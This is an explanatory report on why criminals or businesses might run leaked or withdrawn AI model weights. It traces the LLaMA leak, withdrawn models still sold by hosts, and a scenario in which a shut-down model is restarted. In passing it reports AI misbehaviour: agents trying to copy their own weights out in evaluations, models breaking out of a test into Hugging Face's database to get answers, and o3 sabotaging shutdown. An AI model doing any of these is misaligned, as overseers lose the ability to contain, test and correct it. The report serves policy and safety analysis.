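# Criminal and commercial incentives to run leaked or abandoned AI model weights

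## What are leaked and abandoned model weights, and why does someone have to run them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and together they make up the trained model. Leaked weights circulate without the developer's permission, because someone stole them or broke the terms on which the developer shared them. Abandoned weights belong to a model that its developer has withdrawn, retired or stopped supporting while copies remain. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and a criminal or a business might do so for money. This matters most when the developer shut the model down because it was dangerous, since running a surviving copy could bring the danger back. Nobody has documented a case of someone taking a surviving copy of such a model and selling its services. The evidence comes from related cases: leaked models, models whose safeguards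 someone removed, and chatbots that criminals sell to one another.

### What it takes to run a model

The think tank RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes weights as the "learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". To run a language model, software turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Training happens earlier, costs far more and sets the weights. The developer feeds in enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

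Fine-tuning further adjusts a finished model's weights by training it on a smaller set of new data, to change how it behaves. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, while a criminal might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing requests for malware.

Most people use AI models without handling the weights. They send text to a company's servers and get text back, and the company can monitor what they ask and close their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anybody can download them and run the model on their own machines. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes with concern that Chinese companies in particular tend to release weights.

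A copy of a model's weights is valuable because running a model costs far less than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on whether governments could still restrain AI, writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation) to train, but only a few to run. He puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A data-centre GPU has roughly 80 to 290 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes four to thirteen GPUs, plus some memory for working data.

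*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) is more cautious, warning that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. The two statements are compatible because a handful of GPUs can run one copy for a few users, while a service with thousands of customers needs many more.

Model weights stored on a drive are a table of numbers and do nothing on their own. A person or a program has to load them onto a machine with enough memory and start inference software that applies them in the right order. That software doesn't come with the weights, but for a popular open-weight model it is free and well documented. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model might first have to work out the model's internal layout. To get more than answers in a chat window, the operator also has to supply tools, accounts, a network and a program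 that connects the model's output to them.

This dependence explains where engineers place emergency controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch can turn off a strong system, because it runs across many computers, so companies try to cut off the resources a misbehaving system needs. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that blocks an AI agent's credentials. These measures stop copies that are running on machines the company controls, but they don't erase a file on someone else's drive. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security would go further, with chips that don't run without a valid licence. That could leave a stolen copy with no hardware to run on, but only if the countries with access to such chips coordinated to put the mechanism in all of them.

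### How weights come loose

The simplest way for weights to leave a developer's control is deliberate release. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall those copies and can only stop new downloads from the official page.

A developer may instead share weights with a limited group, such as approved researchers, and a recipient may then pass them on. Meta's LLaMA leaked this way in 2023. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to step in while only a small group has the weights, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

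Weights can also be stolen. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack them, and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals, often after money, to well-resourced states. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting, cites two people familiar with the matter who place both companies at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level security scale. A company at that level can repel ordinary attacks but remains exposed to espionage by technically advanced states. If this is right, a fraud gang probably couldn't steal the best weights from either company directly. It would more plausibly get them second-hand, after a spy, an insider or a careless partner leaked a copy.

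When a developer withdraws a model after release, whether others can still run it depends on how it was released. If the developer published the weights, copies already downloaded still work. If it only rented out access, customers lose the model and the weights stay on the developer's servers. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion essay in Persuasion, describes a case of the second kind, in which the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to disable both. A scavenger would still have had to steal the weights to run either model.

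Developers usually retire a model simply because a newer one has replaced it. The old weights may remain in archives, with a hosting partner, or among the assets of a company that later fails, and people have less and less reason to guard them.

Last, a model might copy its own weights to an outside computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that frontier AI agents have attempted this in controlled evaluations, usually because something in the test set-up prompted them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw no model try this unprompted, although models' success rate on its tests of the capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

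A leak of model weights is different from an agent breaking out of a test, because an agent can get into other people's computers while its weights stay where they were. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and entered the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

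(Distillation, which often comes up in the same arguments, is something else again. A company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's, as American officials accuse the developer of the Chinese model Kimi of doing. That copies some abilities and no weights.)

A buyer may not care which of these routes a copy took, because a faithful copy contains the same numbers and does the same calculations whether a developer published it or a thief sold it. Someone who wants phishing emails will ask what the model can do and what it costs. A legitimate company has more reason to ask about origin, since it has assets a developer could sue for. Even a criminal might worry that an earlier holder had tampered with the file. But customers who only rent access see a text box and a brand name, and often can't tell which model they are using.

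### The restart scenario

Suppose a developer shuts down one of its models after discovering that it has escaped containment or pursued aims that nobody gave it. Copies of its weights survive, and someone who has one starts the model again because running it makes money.

The best-supported link in this chain is that copies survive. Barnett points out that ordinary training produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save numerous checkpoints. Even tamper-proof logs couldn't prove that every copy was gone, because an attacker might extract weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and a dishonest developer would find this easier than any outsider. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, but his concern is what one state can prove to another. A developer may well erase every copy, though outsiders couldn't be sure of it.

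Blocking a model in one country does little to stop someone from hosting a copy in another. The British government gave this as a reason for rejecting a national kill switch, according to TechRadar's *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar point in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. She also distinguishes systems that humans run on computers beyond American jurisdiction from systems that run fully on their own. The restart scenario requires only systems that humans run.

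In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the most extreme case of trying to remove a model that has already spread. He defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss-of-control event, in which AI operates outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. He assumes that this system is spreading across the world and threatens catastrophe, and examines what the United States could do quickly and alone.

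It could detonate nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike.

It could try to shut down the internet. The easiest target is the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would contain the model without eradicating it.

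It could also release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue model or crowd it off the computers it occupies. Vermeer considers this relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. Overall, he judges that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution.

He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be the obvious response to one criminal with a rented server, so his pessimism doesn't apply to every restarted model. In one respect, though, a stored copy is harder to deal with than anything he analyses, because a disconnected drive would survive an internet shutdown and hunting programs couldn't reach it. This is an inference from his analysis; he mentions restoration from backups only in passing, as one way an AI might recover from the pulse.

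### Selling access and direct use

An operator with a working copy can sell access to it. Customers pay by the month or by the amount of text, and do what they like with the output. The sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed for fraud, worked on this model. Alternatively the operator can keep the copy private and use it directly, either to commit crimes or to do paid work such as programming, and live off the proceeds. (Someone could also sell the file outright, but then the buyer faces the same choice.)

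The appeal of scavenged weights depends on whether the operator sells access to the model or uses it directly. Sellers have to advertise, which exposes them to the police and the original developer, and they have to keep the service running whenever customers want it. The model's name can also help or hurt sales. Direct users need no customers for the model, can run it when hardware is cheap, and don't have to tell anyone which model it is. But their income depends on their own skill at fraud or at finding clients. In either case, the scavenged model has to earn the operator more than the best alternative would, and that alternative may be a free open-weight model.

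### Abilities and aims

These operators want a model's abilities, such as writing working code, finding flaws in software or keeping up a convincing conversation. Loading the weights into suitable software restores those abilities. It is much less clear whether this also restores the model's aims, meaning the outcomes it steers toward without being asked, such as avoiding shutdown or spreading copies of itself. The aims may not return because behaviour depends on the model's instructions, tools and surroundings as well as its weights. A restarted copy also has no record of what earlier copies did unless someone saved that record and supplied it.

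In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for a test, and the models broke in to get the answers. A copy of the same weights used to write phishing emails would have no test to cheat on, but it might still have the readiness to go around obstacles that led to the break-in. Nobody could predict where that would affect its behavior.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, questions whether a copy of the weights is the same agent at all. If it isn't, stealing the weights need not count as the agent escaping, and the agent's goals might not extend to its copies. The paper cites experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers asked it to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already avoided shutdown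 did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. *How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that at least some models' self-interest extends to their copies.

Changes in wording seem like weak evidence for that claim. The experiments better support a simpler one, that the same weights resist shutdown more or less often depending on what the operator tells the model. A new operator would therefore have some influence over which behaviour returns, perhaps without knowing it. Someone who restarts a model to write scam emails has no interest in reviving its old aims, but is still running the weights that misbehaved before.

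## What happened after LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023?

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) lists four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights). Meta licensed the models for non-commercial research and granted access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Approved applicants downloaded the weights to their own machines. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the files on the open internet. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

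The leaked files were valuable because the models performed well for their size. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced them, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which is more than ten times its size, and that the 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with much larger models from Google. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model that the public could download.

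### The leak and the takedowns

On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights, which let people download them in pieces from one another's computers without a central server. Someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, who compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched.

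Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, has described how he helped to spread LLaMA's weights. The torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, but in the partly downloaded files he found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. At 220 megabytes a second, it could deliver all four models (about 235 gigabytes) in about 18 minutes. He shared the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser then set up a replacement in 90 minutes by copying the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. He assumes that thousands of people used it.

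Money doesn't seem to have been the motive. Presser says he found the idea of pulling it off too enticing to resist. Nobody has publicly identified the original leaker, but Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) suggest in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that many people in technology think it unjust for companies to hoard such models, or are angry at being denied a new toy. So a profit-seeking operator may not have to steal weights, because other people may copy them without being paid and the operator can use those copies.

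Meta responded with takedown requests. Users had re-uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, and a Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, posted a notice in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta considered a page there an unauthorised distribution of its property. The uploads that Meta complained about soon went offline. On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's repository. The next day, GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories, made up of his and 402 copies by other users.

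Presser's repository held a script for downloading the weights, and removing it didn't affect the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded. In June, a US Senate (2023) letter from Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley still described the full model as available to anyone in the world. The takedowns probably made the leaked copy less convenient for legitimate companies, which tend to get their models from sites like Hugging Face.

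### Running it on ordinary computers

When LLaMA's weights leaked, it wasn't obvious that many people could use them. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people didn't own the hardware to run the largest version.

The main obstacle to running the leaked models was memory. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, so the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, needs 130 gigabytes. The A100, the standard data-centre GPU of the time, had at most 80. Storing each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, reduces the total to 32.5 gigabytes, which fits on one A100 or in the memory of an expensive laptop, with room left for the working data.

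This compression is called quantization. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software has to round. It divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and replaces every weight with the nearest of 16 levels on that scale. The scales add a little to the file size, and the rounding makes the model slightly worse.

On 10 March, one week after the leak, the developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on a personal computer. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) reports that the program shrank the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8, and that Willison ran both on his laptop. On 12 March another developer ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, where it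 took ten seconds to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). The next day, someone ran it on a phone at 26 seconds per token.

A model that slow had little practical use. By early May, though, a Google engineer was claiming that models ran at five tokens a second on the same kind of phone. The claim was in a leaked internal memo that Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) named the engineer as Luke Sernau.

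The hobbyists also worked out how to get decent text from the model. For the first few days, the consensus on Twitter was that LLaMA was bad. Presser attributed this to the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model's word choices too random and did nothing to stop it from repeating itself. He thought the output came close to GPT-3's with better settings. Anyone who picked up LLaMA later could reuse what the hobbyists had learned.

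### Models built on LLaMA

Meta trained LLaMA only to continue text, so a user who wanted to learn about relativity had to type the beginning of an explanation and let the model finish it. Turning LLaMA into something like ChatGPT required fine-tuning, and researchers at Stanford showed on 13 March how little that took. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 instructions with good responses, which they had generated with an OpenAI model, and called the result Alpaca.

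Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) prohibits commercial use for three reasons: LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models, and the team hadn't designed adequate safety measures. Stanford at first held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*. The Stanford Alpaca project later published only a "weight diff", made by subtracting LLaMA's weights from Alpaca's. The diff is useless by itself, but anyone who has LLaMA's weights can add the diff to them to recover Alpaca.

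This respected Meta's licence, since Stanford never distributed a working model. But it also worked for people with leaked copies, because their files were identical to the official ones and the addition gave the same result. Stanford's licensed research therefore made the leaked weights more useful.

Another technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), made fine-tuning practical for individuals. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which is about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps the table unchanged and learns a correction to it, formed by multiplying two thin tables, for example one of 4,096 × 8 and one of 8 × 4,096. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. A programmer called Eric Wang used LoRA to repeat Alpaca's training within hours on a single gaming GPU. A typical update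 cost around $100, according to the Google memo.

More models followed that spring. A group from several universities trained Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters, for about $300, using ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The company Nomic produced GPT4All for $100. Berkeley's Koala also cost $100, and in more than half of comparisons users either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. These figures all come from the memo, which argued that Google should take free models more seriously, and Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it. A preference for one chatbot's answers in a short test also does not show that it is equally capable.

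It is hard to say how much of this work depended on the leak. Stanford was negotiating with Meta and accepted its terms, so it presumably had a licensed copy. Vicuna and Koala came from universities, the kind of applicant Meta had in mind, though the memo doesn't say how either team got the weights. Even Alfredo Ortega, the 4chan user behind a Discord chatbot that people prompted into producing hate speech, said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. The memo asserts that much of the innovation used leaked weights but doesn't show this for any model it names. The leaked and licensed weights were identical, so the finished models can't show which copy was used. The leak's clearest contribution was to give access to people like Presser, who tested the model, fixed its settings and passed it on.

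### Who made money

No account from that spring names anyone who sold access to the leaked model. A small operator might have done so quietly, but there are good reasons to think few tried.

A modest business could afford the hardware. Presser put the price of renting an A100 at about $2 an hour, or $1,440 for a month of continuous use. The licence was a bigger obstacle for anyone trading openly, since it prohibited commercial products whether the copy was official or leaked. According to the Google memo, individuals could largely ignore the licence because Meta would find it impractical to sue them all, but companies had less freedom to do so.

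The memo also suggests that people could share LoRA updates independently of Meta's licence, because each update is a separate file. That is an engineer's reading of the law, and Stanford took the opposite view, concluding that Alpaca inherited LLaMA's restrictions. Even if the engineer was right, a customer would still have needed LLaMA to run the update.

A seller also had nothing exclusive to offer. Fortune (2024) reports that developers loved the leaked model because it was both free and state-of-the-art. The memo suggests that few people would pay for a restricted Google product when a good unrestricted one is free, and the same reasoning applies to anyone trying to rent out LLaMA. Customers who could run the model themselves had no reason to pay a seller except convenience.

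The memo called Meta the "one clear winner" because outsiders were improving models built on its architecture, and Meta could use their improvements in its own products without paying them.

### The warnings about spam and phishing

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in the worst position, still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Willison, who was delighted to have LLaMA on his laptop, listed romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalisation among its likely uses.

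Kapoor and Narayanan doubted this, because models only slightly less capable had been public for years and they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They argued that spammers had always found it much harder to find the few people who would fall for a message than to write it. They cited a paper claiming that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, to filter out everyone but the most gullible. They later stopped relying on it, after the ethnographer Jenna Burrell pointed out that Nigerian scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. Their main argument does not depend on that paper, but it applies best to mass email. A model that can hold a personalised conversation with each victim does some of the work that used to limit the scammer, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought this was probably the biggest threat.

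They proposed that people should reconsider the risk if reports of malicious use stayed conspicuously absent over the next few months. The senators' letter came three months after the leak, and both senators had good reason to cite the worst cases they could find. Their examples for LLaMA were people using it to generate Tinder profiles and automate the conversations, and Stanford withdrawing its public Alpaca demo over false and troubling answers. For malware, phishing and financial fraud, they cited ChatGPT, which criminals could already use without any weights.

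The letter does show why a criminal might prefer LLaMA. When asked to write a note in which someone's son begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. Meta hadn't trained LLaMA to refuse requests, so users didn't have to remove safeguards first, as they later did with other models.

By June 2023, the predicted flood hadn't shown up in the public record. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, and a criminal who runs a model at home leaves no logs with a developer. When a reader raised this objection at the time, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that software for recognising AI-written text is unreliable on single messages but works much better on large numbers of them. Such software might reveal a wave of machine-written spam, but not whether LLaMA wrote it.

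### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 40% more data than the original LLaMA, offered versions fine-tuned for conversation, and allowed most commercial use.

Llama 2's release removed nearly all the leaked copy's value to businesses, because the new model was better, also free, and came with permission to use it. People who didn't care about permission also had little reason to prefer the older model. The one small exception was its 33-billion-parameter version, which had no counterpart in Llama 2. At 4 bits per weight, that version needs about 16.5 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming GPU, whereas the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needs 35 gigabytes. A hobbyist with one such GPU might reasonably have kept the leaked file.

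Willison had guessed in March that, unless Meta relaxed the licence, LLaMA would end up just showing that such models could run at home, and people would move on to something fully open. Meta released a successor with a more relaxed licence, and people switched to it. Copies of the original still existed, but few people had a reason to run them.

Meta never got the leaked copies back, and volunteers made the model much cheaper to run. It is less certain how far this applies to a dangerous model. LLaMA was about as capable as GPT-3, which is very weak by 2026 standards, and its smaller versions fitted on a laptop. A top open model today has a terabyte of weights, which would still take up about 250 gigabytes if compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4, so far fewer hobbyists could help. LLaMA also hadn't escaped or defied anyone, so its users never had to consider whether it would act against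 them. Meta published an improved version five months after the leak, which a developer that had shut down a rogue model would be unlikely to do. The developer's competitors might still release something just as good, which would undercut anyone running the leaked or abandoned weights in the same way.

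## Are models that were leaked or withdrawn kept in commercial use?

Companies have openly sold access to some withdrawn models for years. Leaked models are harder to find on sale, at least under their own names. The licence seems to be the main difference. If the developer once gave the public permission to use the weights, a hosting company can advertise the model with little fear of a lawsuit, even after the developer withdraws it. None of the models below had escaped or defied its developer, though worries about harmful output contributed to several withdrawals.

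### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released a family of language models called WizardLM-2. The largest was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft deleted it a few hours later. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, citing The Information, reports that the team had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing. Several people who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

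OctoAI, which rented out access to open-weight models, rushed to offer WizardLM-2 and kept offering it after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest after the withdrawal, with Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic. OctoAI then had a testing firm, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft had skipped. Vijil used 9,900 prompts chosen to provoke replies such as insults, threats and sexual content, and a second model judged the replies. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the Mixtral model that Microsoft had started from and 92.93 for an older, popular model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

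The last of those figures, the overall score for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, looks like a mistake. The other two models' overall scores are the plain averages of their nine category scores, but Mixtral 8x7B Instruct's nine scores average 98.49. If that is its correct overall score, WizardLM-2 was much less toxic than its base model and about as toxic as a model already in wide use. OctoAI had an obvious interest in a good result, but the test is consistent with the explanation that Microsoft withdrew the model over a missed procedure, and it shows no sign of a hidden danger.

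Several companies have charged for access to WizardLM-2 8x22B, which Microsoft withdrew. LLM Reference, a price-comparison site, lists four providers at $0.50 to $0.65 per million tokens and a fifth, OctoAI, at $1.20, though it marks OctoAI's service as discontinued. One of the four, Novita AI, was selling access in October 2025 on its page *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b*. A year later, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hosting companies, still offered the model at $0.62 on its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B*. The description there credits the model to Microsoft but doesn't mention the withdrawal.

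The model has stayed on sale for two and a half years, though probably with few customers. It ranked 240th for the week on OpenRouter in May 2026. At $0.62 per million tokens, a host would have to sell about 1.6 billion tokens to bring in $1,000, and it has to pay for its GPUs out of that. One of the re-uploads, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was downloaded 9,808 times in a month in mid-2026, but a single automated system can download the same file many times.

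This model has 141 billion parameters, which take up 282 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so running it uncompressed requires at least four 80-gigabyte GPUs. Customers therefore have a practical reason to rent it from a host, which can spread the cost of the GPUs over many customers.

The re-upload's page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and states that its copyright grant is irrevocable. If Microsoft's original release had the same licence, as it appears to have had, hosts have a strong argument that they may keep selling access even if Microsoft objects. They have also used Microsoft's name in public for years, which suggests that the company hasn't tried very hard to stop them.

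### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The New York company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI, another company involved in Stable Diffusion, objected almost immediately, and Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* lists a notice from Stability AI dated 20 October. Hugging Face staff marked the rights to the model as disputed on its page while they waited for a formal legal request. The page stayed up for almost two years.

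Runway itself removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company as calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. Runway had also faced outside pressure. The Stanford Internet Observatory had found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data, and called this version the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. One of its researchers wanted such models withdrawn from distribution. Days before the removal, David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available.

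Other people quickly replaced the missing page. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file with the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, as Runway's original. Comfy-Org describes the model as several generations out of date and keeps it for purposes such as testing old software. In November 2025, however, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, a page run by volunteers, showed an unlabeled figure of 2.36 million beside its copy. This appears to be a count of recent downloads, which would make the model by far the most widely used in this section.

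Companies still charge to run Stable Diffusion 1.5. DeepInfra's *stable diffusion v1 5* was online in September 2025, and in January 2026 Replicate's *stable diffusion v1 5* listed a price of about $0.054 per run. Replicate also says that people can run the model on their own computers. A run typically finishes within 39 seconds on an A100, and a full 39-second run works out to about $5 an hour for the GPU. Presser's estimate for renting an A100 in 2023 was $2 an hour. The customer is therefore paying for hardware and convenience, and the price doesn't seem to include a premium for a model its publisher has withdrawn.

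Most legitimate use of abandoned weights probably happens through hosting companies that already have GPUs, billing and software, and can add another model at little cost. A few customers who built something on the old model and don't want to rebuild it may be enough reason to host it, even if the company doesn't expect the model to have a great future.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan. He had made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, a free open-weight language model, on posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, which is notorious for racism and other hate speech. According to The Gradient's *GPT-4chan lessons* (2022), bots running the model wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board over a few days. Kilcher then put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

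In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why the bots had been allowed to post unfiltered. Hugging Face's chief executive replied that the company had decided to keep the model up because researchers might learn from it, but had switched off the button for trying it online. After more complaints, Hugging Face restricted access and soon disabled it completely. By then, people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times. One user put the weights on the Internet Archive and posted the link in the same discussion.

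Nobody seems to have made money from the model. Kilcher's video carried no advertising, and the people who copied the model gave it away. A year or more later, users in the Hugging Face discussion *1 years aniversay since model blocked* were still swapping links and trying to run it on a free Google service rather than pay for a computer, but the service didn't have enough memory.

Kilcher defended the release by arguing that GPT-J or a list of swear words would work just as well as GPT-4chan for any harmful purpose. The Gradient's article argues that a model already tuned to produce abuse saves a harasser work. The fine-tuning did save work, which could have given the model commercial value, but, as with LLaMA, a seller had nothing exclusive to offer.

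### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures. In early October 2022, someone broke into its systems and leaked its software and image models. Its owner, Anlatan, had never published the weights, so anyone who ran the leaked copies was using stolen property or something close to it.

Hobbyists picked up the leaked NovelAI models, and Anlatan tried to have them taken down. In a demand to GitHub, it complained that a user was linking to the leaked files and had copied part of its server software, and said it had caught the same user once before. Hugging Face also lists a notice from NovelAI dated 22 November 2022. Despite these efforts, in March 2025 Hugging Face still hosted *animefull latest ckpt*, which its description called leaked NovelAI models. It had been downloaded 12 times in the previous month.

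The leaked weights may have stayed in use longer as part of other models, through a technique called merging. Merging takes two models with the same internal layout and averages each pair of corresponding weights, usually giving one model more influence than the other. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.50 in the other, a 70:30 merge produces 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.29. The merged model often blends the styles of both, and merging takes minutes on an ordinary computer because it involves no training. NovelAI had built its model on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so hobbyists could merge it with the many other models built on the same base.

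Merging also obscures where a model came from. The merged file has a different hash from either parent and may contain no weights that match the leaked file. An expert could still look for statistical similarities, but a hosting company that checks uploads against a list of known files would find no match.

The best-known suspected case is Anything V3, an anime model from late 2022. A hobbyist who made a later merge says on Hugging Face that it uses a version of Anything V3 with "most of the NAI removed" (NAI usually means NovelAI). This passing remark doesn't prove that Anything V3 contains NovelAI's leaked weights. If it does, leaked weights reached the commercial market in diluted form. In August 2025, immers.cloud's *anything-v3.0* offered the model on a hosting company's servers, described its licence as allowing commercial use, and gave customers no reason to suspect a leak.

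NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* explains that the company removed a version of its first anime model from the service and published the weights. The full version of what NovelAI calls its oldest anime model is also public for research and personal use, but its terms exclude commercial use. *Update README.md*, an edit proposed by TheFresh (2024), shows that the full version was online by September 2024, at most two years after the leak. NovelAI doesn't say whether these are the files that leaked. The release left hobbyists with less reason to look for the leaked files, though businesses still had no permission to use the model.

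### Mistral's miqu

In late January 2024, a language model called miqu appeared on 4chan. People wanted it because it was surprisingly good. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that miqu mostly matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best open-weight model, in early community tests, though such tests are often rough.

VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked model was an old one that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mistral had quantized it and added a watermark, a hidden mark that can help show where a copy came from.

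Quantization made miqu easier to run at home but harder to build on. Software can convert the compressed weights back into 16-bit numbers for fine-tuning, but it can't restore the precision lost in compression.

It isn't clear whether anyone sold access to miqu. A company that did so openly would have taken a risk, since Mistral had publicly identified the model as its own and could use the watermark to support that claim. It would also have had to compete with Mixtral, which performed about as well in early tests and was licensed for commercial use, making it the better choice for a legitimate business.

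### Demand for retired models

Customers sometimes want a particular old model even when a more capable one is available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

GPT-4o's withdrawal showed that some people will pay for a model its developer considers obsolete. These users cared about the model's personality as well as the quality of its answers, so a newer model wouldn't have been a good substitute. OpenAI never lost control of the weights, but an operator with a leaked copy would have had something exclusive to offer these users, which nobody renting out LLaMA ever had.

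This market is easy to overestimate. Users partly missed their chat history, stored memories and a familiar app, none of which comes with the weights. Many would also hesitate to confide in an anonymous website. Complaining to OpenAI is free, so the number of complaints is weak evidence of how many users would have paid a stranger for access.

### What holds companies back

A company that wants to run leaked weights has several legal problems, although the law is less clear than developers might like.

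A developer that shares weights under an agreement can sue a recipient who breaks the terms for breach of contract. Mistral could have had such a claim against its customer in the miqu leak. Someone who finds the file on 4chan usually hasn't agreed to any terms, so the developer needs a different claim against them.

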